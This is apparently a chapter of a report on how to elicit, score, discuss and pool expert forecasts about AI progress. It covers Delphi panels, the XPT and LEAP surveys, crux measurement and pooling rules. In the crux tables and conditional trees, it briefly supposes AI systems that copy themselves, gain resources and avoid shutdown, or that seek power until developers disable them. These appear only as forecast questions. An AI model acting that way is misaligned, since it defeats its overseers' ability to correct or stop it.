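To test forecasts about jumps, one could have asked how likely AI was to solve a problem much harder than any it had solved before, such as one rated at least ten points higher. It would also help to decide in advance what each answer would mean. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* did this before the contest, separating results that would generate hype from those that would reveal something new.

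### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Some of the most relevant questions will not resolve in time to be useful. Yudkowsky, for example, doubted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before AI ended the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until just before the end. Similarly, Sempere notes that people have little reason to bet on AI bringing unimaginable wealth, because the money would be worth least to them if they won.

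Reciprocal scoring avoids waiting for the outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. An organiser might ask one group for the chance of a jump by 2040, ask a second group to predict the first group's median, and pay the second group according to how close they come. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce honest answers because teams that expect the others to aim for accuracy can best match them by doing the same.

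Some experimental evidence supports scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned people to different scoring methods on questions that resolved. Those scored this way were as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that scores based on how closely forecasters agreed with their peers were also a valid and reliable measure of talent. Organisers can calculate such scores as soon as the forecasts are in. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend predictions of other people's judgments as a supplement to ordinary scoring for long-range scenarios.

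For jumps, the method has a serious weakness, because it rewards agreement. In the earlier example, nine experts say 2% and a tenth, who has private evidence, says 40%, so the panel's median is 2%. If the tenth expert has to predict that median, answering 2% gets a perfect score, while answering 40% gives a squared error of 0.14. The expert therefore scores worse for revealing information that a planner needs.

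Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Forecasters who all underestimate AI progress, as in the XPT, could predict one another's forecasts well and still be wrong. Reciprocal scores may help find careful forecasters, but an organiser should ask separately for each expert's own probability and not reduce anyone's weight just for disagreeing.

### Questions settled by a later panel

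Another option is to let a future panel decide what happened, which works best for narrow judgments. In LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, for instance, five mathematicians were to decide whether AI had given "substantial assistance". A majority had to agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

LEAP's first survey posed a much broader question for a later panel to judge. It described three scenarios for 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, no human freelancer could outperform AI. The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the original report called a 23% chance of rapid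 progress.

titotal, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post about the error, shows that the share of the panel someone expects to choose "rapid" can differ considerably from both the probability of rapid progress and the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer.

Adapting titotal's example, suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will choose it if it does not. The expected share is

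0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is 36%, not the expert's own 23%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because the expert considers that share most likely.

Few panellists are likely to have worked this out during the survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". But nobody knows which question each expert was answering, so even the corrected report can't show what they believed.

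The institute asked about the panel because its votes will give a definite result against which to score the forecasts, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. It also trusts the panel as a whole more than any single expert. titotal accepts that forecasts need scoring, but would first ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario. The institute could then ask them how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and what share of the panel would choose it if progress really had been rapid. Comparing the answers would separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel.

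LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence was clearer because it concerned a definite event. It asked for the probability that more than half of panellists will agree that such AI exists before 2100. The answer still combines a forecast about AI with one about how the panellists will judge it.

Forecasters can read even a carefully defined question in different ways, as they did with the threefold speedup in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). LEAP dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. Organisers can find such problems by asking a few people to explain their answers in a trial run, before using the question to decide how much weight anyone's forecasts get.

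## Structured group discussion: Delphi and its variants

In the Delphi method, experts exchange anonymous written estimates instead of meeting. This is meant to ensure that when they change their minds, they do so because they have learned something, not because the person who disagrees with them is senior or talks the most. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the late 1940s and 1950s, and governments and companies have used it for technology forecasts ever since.

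### How a Delphi panel works

In the first round, each expert answers the questions privately. The organiser calculates the median and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers, and sends them to everyone without saying who gave which answer. In the second round, the experts can keep or revise their estimates, and the organiser usually asks those outside the middle half for their reasons. In the third, the experts see a summary of those reasons and can revise again. Some panels add a fourth round for counterarguments. The organiser then reports the final median as the group's answer and the quartiles as a measure of agreement.

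Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes the forecast that made Delphi widely known. They sent four questionnaires, about two months apart, to six panels on subjects including scientific breakthroughs, automation and space travel. In all, 82 people took part. Gordon and Helmer knew that a forecast based on existing technology would leave out discontinuous advances, so they began by asking the science panel which breakthroughs were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. This produced a list of 49. Panel members then estimated how likely each breakthrough was in successive periods, and these estimates gave the year by which each member thought it had an even chance of happening.

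Gordon and Helmer asked respondents, for example, when the use of drugs to change personality would be widespread and socially accepted. The median answer moved from 2050 to 2000 and finally to 1983, while the span of the middle half of the answers narrowed from 66 years to 20. They also reworded some questions between rounds, so not all of the movement came from feedback. Across the questions they repeated, the final span was typically five-eighths as wide as the first.

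### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

Many of the predictions eventually came true, according to Bauman's short RAND retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020). Artificial organs keep people alive, and computers translate between languages. But the dates were often much too early. The automation panel expected grammatically correct machine translation in the mid-to-late 1970s, about four decades before it became good enough for everyday use. It also expected automation to displace a quarter of the workforce in those years, which did not happen. The forecasts for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon. The population panel's date was too late, since it expected the world to reach about 8 billion people by 2100 and the population reached that number in 2022.

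A Delphi panel can become more confident and less accurate, as happened in one automation forecast. Gordon and Helmer asked the panel when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third questionnaire, the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, the median was 1990 and the range had narrowed to 1984 to 2000. Machines could not do this until the 2020s, so the earlier range extended to roughly the right time and the final one ended about two decades too soon. Feedback may not be the only cause, because before the last round Gordon and Helmer explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could answer the printed questions, which made the task sound easier.

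The two organisers didn't expect the method to predict jumps. They wrote that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs" and could only narrow down the dates of developments people could already foresee.

Later Delphi forecasts have a mixed record. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) went back to the contributors to a 1969 forecast and found that it had been too optimistic. Japan has run national Delphi surveys on science and technology since about 1970. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come about at least in part. But the share that had fully come about roughly 20 years after each survey fell from 28% for the first to 10% for the fifth. Neither study had a comparison group that answered only once, so they can't show whether the extra rounds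 helped.

### What feedback does to accuracy

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes a series of experiments at RAND in which students estimated facts from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80.

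The group's accuracy usually improved, partly because the students who moved towards the middle tended to have started further from the truth than those who kept their first estimates. But how far each student moved depended mainly on their distance from the median, and much less on their distance from the truth. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much, because the spread shrank by more than the gain in accuracy justified. Agreement was therefore a weaker sign of accuracy after feedback than before it.

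Face-to-face discussion did not produce more accurate answers. In one experiment, groups using questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and groups that met were more accurate on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another, students discussed the questions in threes after receiving feedback, and their median answer improved on nine questions and got worse on eight.

A larger body of evidence favours Delphi. Rowe and Wright reviewed the published comparisons in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. In 12 studies, Delphi groups beat the simple average of people who had not interacted. They lost in two studies and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would have about a 0.6% chance of winning at least 12 of the 14 decided studies. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi won five studies, lost one and tied two. It had no consistent advantage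 over other structured methods.

These counts show how often Delphi did better, but not by how much. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method, so the results may not apply to a panel of specialists forecasting decades ahead.

### When the median pulls a well-informed minority

Moving towards the median helps when the people furthest from it know the least. With a jump, they may know the most. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a new training method will produce a jump within two years. Two of them have seen an unpublished experiment and say 60%. The other eight say 5%. In each new round, the two see that the median is 5% and move halfway towards it:

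| Round | Eight experts | Two experts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 32.5% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 18.75% | 7.75% | 5% |

The gap between the two camps shrinks by three-quarters, although nobody has learned anything about the experiment. If 60% was the right probability, the mean forecast was 44 points too low in the first round and is 52 points too low in the third. But if the two experts had misread their experiment, the same movement would have improved the forecast.

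The usual Delphi summary would hide the disagreement from the start. Because eight of the ten experts say 5%, the median and both quartiles are 5%, and the panel appears to agree completely. An organiser worried about jumps should report every answer, or at least the highest and lowest. Keeping the first-round answers also lets a planner see that two people began at 60%.

The organiser should also ask the minority for reasons and ask the majority to respond to them. If the two experts described their experiment and persuaded the other eight to move halfway towards 60%, the mean would rise to 38%. When critics said that relying on the median was unfair to people with unusual views, who might turn out to be right, Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi gives such people a chance to make their case. But they admitted that they should have insisted more on hearing it, even if that took another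 round.

In Dalkey's experiments, circulating reasons did not make students' answers more accurate, but the students were guessing at almanac facts and had no experimental results to share. Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle for AI forecasting, because company staff may not be free to explain what they have seen. Gordon and Helmer had this problem with their panel on future weapons, whose members had to withhold any military secrets they knew.

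Another remedy Dalkey suggested was to tell each person only where their answer ranked in the group. Someone who learns they gave the second-highest estimate has a reason to check it but can't copy anyone else's number.

### IDEA, the Sheffield framework and tournament teams

Three later methods allow more open discussion than Delphi, and they differ in how the group reaches its final answer:

| Method | How people exchange views | Final answer |
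|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written summaries | Median of the last round |
| IDEA | Open discussion between two private estimates | Average of the second estimates |
| Sheffield | A meeting led by a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Tournament team | Continuing online discussion | Median or weighted average of the latest forecasts |

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research the question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's estimates, discuss the differences and clear up confusion about the wording. Nobody has to agree, because each person makes a second private estimate and the organiser averages them. Hemming and colleagues tested the method in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), with 76 people in eight groups forecasting 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion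 generally improved both individual and group estimates, and group averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates.

The Sheffield framework also starts with private judgments, but the group then agrees on a single probability distribution. To make that possible, the facilitator doesn't ask the experts to abandon their own views. They have to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. In the earlier example, an observer who saw a one-in-four chance that the two experts were right about the experiment would arrive at

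0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 5% = 19%.

This gives the minority's evidence some weight even if the majority remains unconvinced. However, a confident speaker can sway the group's idea of what the observer would think. There is little direct evidence on how much the discussion improves accuracy, partly because analysts mostly use the framework for quantities whose true values are unknown.

In tournament teams, members share news and arguments but keep their own forecasts, which they can update at any time. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that teams in the Good Judgment Project were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone. A later reanalysis casts doubt on how much of that gain came from teamwork. Even so, discussion seems to have helped more here than in Dalkey's experiments, possibly because his students couldn't look anything up. Team members could bring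 in new facts, and their scores showed them when they had been wrong.

### Discussion in the XPT

The 2022 XPT gave its participants far more opportunity to persuade one another than most Delphi panels do. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams, which the organisers merged into mixed teams for the third stage. In the fourth stage, each team read and answered another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers offered prizes for good explanations.

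The AI experts and superforecasters changed their forecasts little. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Some participants blame poor engagement. One said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member thought extinction impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which makes no sense. A third participant, though, thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

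Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, blamed the design as well. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he found that discussion achieved little after the first couple of weeks. The discussion was spread over 59 questions, and the organisers asked everyone to work on at least 15. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities.

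McCluskey found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success came from addressing one specific objection. When someone doubted that AI could understand cause and effect, McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the problem then seemed more solvable to that person.

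The two groups had also heard different arguments before the tournament. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major threat. Many of the experts may already have debated AI risk with people who shared their concerns, so their agreement, like that of AI companies' staff, is weaker evidence than it seems.

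The organisers may have influenced the forecasts too. Their background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the high estimates on the list as a limit because they didn't want to look extreme. Such numbers can have a large effect. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting a first estimate before showing anyone else's.

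Better engagement would probably have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters, but not closed it. A later adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views worked together and discussed only AI risk, also ended with the two sides far apart. Much of the disagreement was about what AI would be able to do decades later, which no fact available in 2022 could settle. A single median for all 169 participants would have hidden from planners how heavily the answer depended on which group the organisers had recruited.

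## Finding out what forecasters disagree about

When discussion doesn't make forecasts converge, as in the XPT, a planner can still find out why the forecasters disagree. It helps to know first how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

Suppose two people forecast the year in which AI will reach some milestone. One expects 2030 and the other 2050, and each has a standard deviation of ten years. A planner who trusts them equally can merge their forecasts into one distribution centred on 2040. The law of total variance splits its spread into two parts:

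total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their mean estimates

The first part is 10², or 100. The two means are each ten years from 2040, so the second part is also 100. The total variance is therefore 200, half from each part, and the standard deviation is about 14 years. If the planner found out which person to believe, the standard deviation would fall only to ten years.

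*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies the same split to LEAP's experts, after fitting a curve to each expert's percentiles. Across all the questions that asked for ranges, 49% of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance in forecasts of how many American working hours AI would assist in 2030, and 59% in forecasts of the share of new drug sales that would come from AI-discovered drugs that year.

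Asking more experts of the same kind would reduce neither part. The merged forecast for working hours had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points (22 × √0.47). The standard error of the average forecast would therefore be about 1.5 points with 100 randomly chosen experts and 0.75 with 400. The planner would know more precisely what experts think on average, but the merged forecast would be as wide as before. To narrow it, someone has to bring new evidence or work out which experts are right.

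The even split also assumes that the experts' ranges are wide enough. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow. If LEAP's should be twice as wide, the variance within each expert's forecast would be four times as large and would make up 79% of the total, so disagreement between experts would account for much less.

### Meanings, evidence, models and starting assumptions

Some forecasters disagree only because they interpret the question differently, as some of LEAP's panellists probably did when asked about "rapid" progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. A reader of its summary wondered whether that included people deferring to AI advisers that faithfully represented their interests. Forecasters who count this as displacement could give a much earlier date than those who don't, even if they all expect the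 same events.

Forecasters who agree on a definition often still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines*, three people estimated when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13, and that of Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was 40.

Forecasters may also have different evidence. A company researcher who has seen an unpublished experiment and an economist who has studied the spread of electric power can each reason well from what they know. If they can share their evidence, their forecasts should move closer together.

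People who share the same evidence can still disagree about how AI progress works. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. Both knew that AI was good at some things and poor at others, but they disagreed about whether the missing abilities, such as acting independently over long periods, were much harder to develop than the ones AI already had.

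One way to investigate such a dispute is to take the structure of the other person's reasoning and fill in one's own probabilities, as *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. If Barnett did this with Erdil's model and got Erdil's answer, the two would differ mainly in how they structure the problem, whereas if he still got his own answer, they would differ mainly in their probabilities.

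Finally, forecasters may start with different probabilities for an event before they look at the particular evidence. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. The first rises to about 1% and the second to 77%. They agree about how strong the evidence is, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

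The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same starting assumptions must agree once they have common knowledge of one another's probabilities and rationality. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cautions that requiring identical starting assumptions is problematic in practice. Long disagreement between well-informed people therefore does not prove that one side is being unreasonable.

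### Lifland and Erdil on what benchmarks show

The disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Erdil, who later co-founded the company Mechanize, shows why the kind of disagreement matters to a planner. At the time of one exchange between them, Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2031, while Erdil had publicly argued that it was several decades away. Epoch AI attributes much of this difference to how far each of them treats test scores as a sign of progress towards AI that can do people's jobs.

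Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, started from test scores. One of their models forecasts when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and then adds time for AI to get from there to real work at a leading AI company. Erdil looks for signs that AI is already automating work and, according to *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, uses chipmaker Nvidia's revenue as a rough measure.

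Suppose both men expected AI to reach the top of RE-Bench in 2027, but one thought AI would need another 4 years to do real work and the other thought it would need another 25. Their dates for real work would be 2031 and 2052, yet they would get identical scores on every question about the test. A record of forecasting benchmark results can't show which of them is right about the remaining gap.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Lifland and two colleagues agree with more sceptical writers that test scores and real-world usefulness differ, and disagree only about how much. Showing that AI does worse on real work than on tests therefore doesn't settle the dispute. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found such a gap on 18 tasks from two large software projects. AI agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it was, because of missing tests,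 poor formatting or low quality.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) replaced a benchmark's automated grading with review by the people who maintain the software, which is the standard real projects use. Many of the solutions that passed the automated test would have failed this review. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on ability, since agents might do better with human feedback or more careful instructions.

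A single study like this measures the gap at one time, so repeating it with each generation of models would be more useful for this dispute. A rise in the share of test-passing code that maintainers accept would support Lifland's view, while a share that stayed low as scores rose would support Erdil's. Coding is only one kind of work, though. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. The best attempts to measure it are still rather odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager.

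In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. A planner who wanted to narrow that disagreement would learn more from early data on how firms use AI than from another benchmark.

### Measuring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view of the target question, or narrow the gap between two forecasters. To find out how good a crux is, an organiser asks for conditional forecasts. Each person gives the probability of the crux, *c*, and the probability of the target event if the crux happens, *q*₁, and if it does not, *q*₀. To be consistent, these have to average to the person's overall probability, *p*:

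*p* = *c* × *q*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *q*₀

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her expected change is

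0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms instead, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They first calculate how far each possible new probability, *q*, is from the old one:

D(*q*) = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of information is the average of D(*q*₁) and D(*q*₀), weighted by *c* and 1 − *c*. With logarithms to base 10, it is 0.0045 for Alice. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so her crux is worth about 2% of that. The share is small, despite an expected change of 5.6 points, because Alice would still be very unsure whether the catastrophe would happen by 2100 even after learning how her crux resolved.

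To measure how much a crux will narrow the gap between two people's forecasts, the organiser works out the gap under each possible answer and averages the two gaps, weighting each by the probability of that answer. The two people may disagree about that probability too, so Rosenberg and colleagues combine their estimates into one by converting each to odds and taking the geometric mean.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

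Rosenberg and colleagues used these measures in the adversarial collaboration that followed the XPT. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven were concerned about it and were mostly AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

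The target question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

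Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. Participants met in pairs for video calls and tried to summarise each other's views, and by the end each side could describe the other's best arguments well. They also agreed about more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

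The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. The table shows six that would resolve by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
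| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| The computing power needed for a top score in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
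| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The METR question was the best at narrowing the gap, but not by much. Take the sceptic "Blake" and the concerned participant "Yael", whose estimates of the risk were 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink to 19.2. Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which combine to 22%. The expected gap is therefore

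0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points,

about one point less than before. On their logarithmic scale, Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%.

The second-best crux for narrowing the gap is whether AI's efficiency will jump 100-fold within a month. One participant reckoned that efficiency normally improves tenfold every two years, so this would be about four years of progress. Both groups would become more worried if it happened, largely because they thought only AI that was improving itself could do it. The dispute about jumps is therefore part of the dispute about risk, but resolving this crux would remove only 1.4% of the typical pair's disagreement.

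Some answers would increase disagreement. The concerned participant "Riley" put the risk at 30% and would raise it to 33.8% if the five safety researchers did not become much less worried. The sceptic "Claire" put it at almost zero and would keep that estimate either way. Because both thought the researchers were unlikely to become much less worried, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

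Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That may be sensible, since they would presumably have learned something important. But a planner still wouldn't know what those people would have to learn.

AI solved so many open problems in 2026 that the question about novel mathematics may already be resolved. The result surprised nearly every panel, but by both groups' own account it should barely have changed their estimates, so the question was a poor crux for this dispute.

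The sceptics could not have expected to change their estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The project may also have missed better questions, and it didn't cover how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. With only 22 participants, the ranking of most cruxes could easily be due to chance.

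Some adversarial collaborations do change people's beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars who disagree can often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find better cruxes by interviewing people individually. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would bring the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would considerably change that probability. They considered each event at least 10% likely, in some cases given that an earlier event had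 happened.

The answers form a tree. The first question in one combined tree is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have restricted many people's rights or frozen their assets. Each answer leads to the question of whether developers will have had to disable an expensive AI system by 2050 because it was seeking power. The last question is whether anyone will have built a safe form of artificial general intelligence by 2070. Each path ends in a different estimate of the risk, so a reader can see which event matters most and where two people's paths separate.

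The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated 13 of them against the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative.

That comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users choose questions for many reasons besides learning about extinction. The gain is also smaller than it sounds, since even the best interview question was worth only 6.3% of a perfect answer, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The interview question asked about AI causing deaths on a large scale and an ineffective response, so it could resolve yes only after many people had died.

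The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. An organiser interested in jumps could replace extinction with a defined jump, such as ten years of progress at once, and ask experts which events by next year would change their estimates. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has made four of the most informative questions public, and asks forecasters to estimate the risk if each event happens and if it does not.

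### What the kind of disagreement means for weights

If forecasters have understood a question differently, weighting their forecasts won't help, and the organiser should reword the question and ask again. If they have different evidence, a test may make weights unnecessary. In the earlier example, two experts who saw an unpublished experiment gave a 60% chance of a jump, while their eight colleagues gave 5%. If all ten agree that the chance is 65% with a repeatable result and 4% without one, the two experts must be about 92% sure that the result is repeatable, while the other eight must think there is only about a 2% chance that it is. Once another laboratory has tried to repeat the result, all ten will give the same forecast, either 65% or 4%.

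A planner who can't wait for the second laboratory can ask specialists how often results of this kind hold up, which is an easier question than how much to trust each camp on jumps in general. If they say 30%, the chance of a jump is 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 4%, or about 22%.

Disputes over models take longer to resolve because a single result seldom settles them. Lifland and Erdil could each state now how quickly they expect the gap between AI performance on tests and on real work to close. As measurements came in, a planner could give more weight to whichever forecast was closer, and should give little weight to their scores on benchmark questions.

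Track records are least useful when the dispute is about starting assumptions. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction. If the concerned group's original 25% risk is spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, about 2.3 points of it fall before 2030, so reaching 2030 safely would shift the odds towards the sceptics by a factor of only 1.02.

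By then, most of the project's shorter-term questions will have answers, and one group may turn out to have forecast AI's abilities much better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should increase trust in that group's view of 2100. Since both groups already expected AI to surpass people at most work this century, a good record on abilities would be weak evidence that a group is right about what happens afterwards.

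## Combining the forecasts into one estimate

Forecasters usually still disagree somewhat after they have clarified the question and shared their evidence, but a planner may need a single number. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one using a stated rule, and different rules can give very different answers.

Suppose four forecasters put the chance of one jump at 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean of their probabilities is 21.5%. The median is 12.5%, halfway between the two middle forecasts. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies the odds together before taking a root:

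pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The four odds are 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.000199, and its fourth root is 0.119. Converting back gives a probability of 0.119/1.119, or 10.6%.

Extremising pushes a pooled forecast away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 0.119 become 0.041, and the estimate falls from 10.6% to 3.9%.

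The table shows how each rule responds when one forecaster becomes more extreme:

| Rule | Original forecasts | Lowest falls from 1% to 0.01% | Highest rises from 60% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 21.5% | 21.3% | 30.3% |
| Median | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.6% | 3.6% | 18.3% |
| Geometric mean, extremised | 3.9% | 0.7% | 9.6% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes when someone's forecast falls from 1% to 0.01%, although that person now thinks the jump is a hundred times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this in its favour, because it gives weight to experts' low probabilities. But a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled estimate 0%, whatever the other forecasts are, unless one of them is 100%, in which case the formula is undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One*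 (2026), a study of pooling AI forecasters, follows a convention of returning 50% in that case. An organiser can avoid these problems by setting a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%, but the choice of minimum then affects the result.

### What each rule assumes

The right rule depends on why the forecasts differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim show in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) that the mean of probabilities is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose each of the four forecasters relies on a different theory of AI progress, and a planner thinks each theory is equally likely to be the right one. The chance of a jump is then the mean of the four forecasts, 21.5%. If a jump would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $215 million. The geometric mean of odds would give $106 million.

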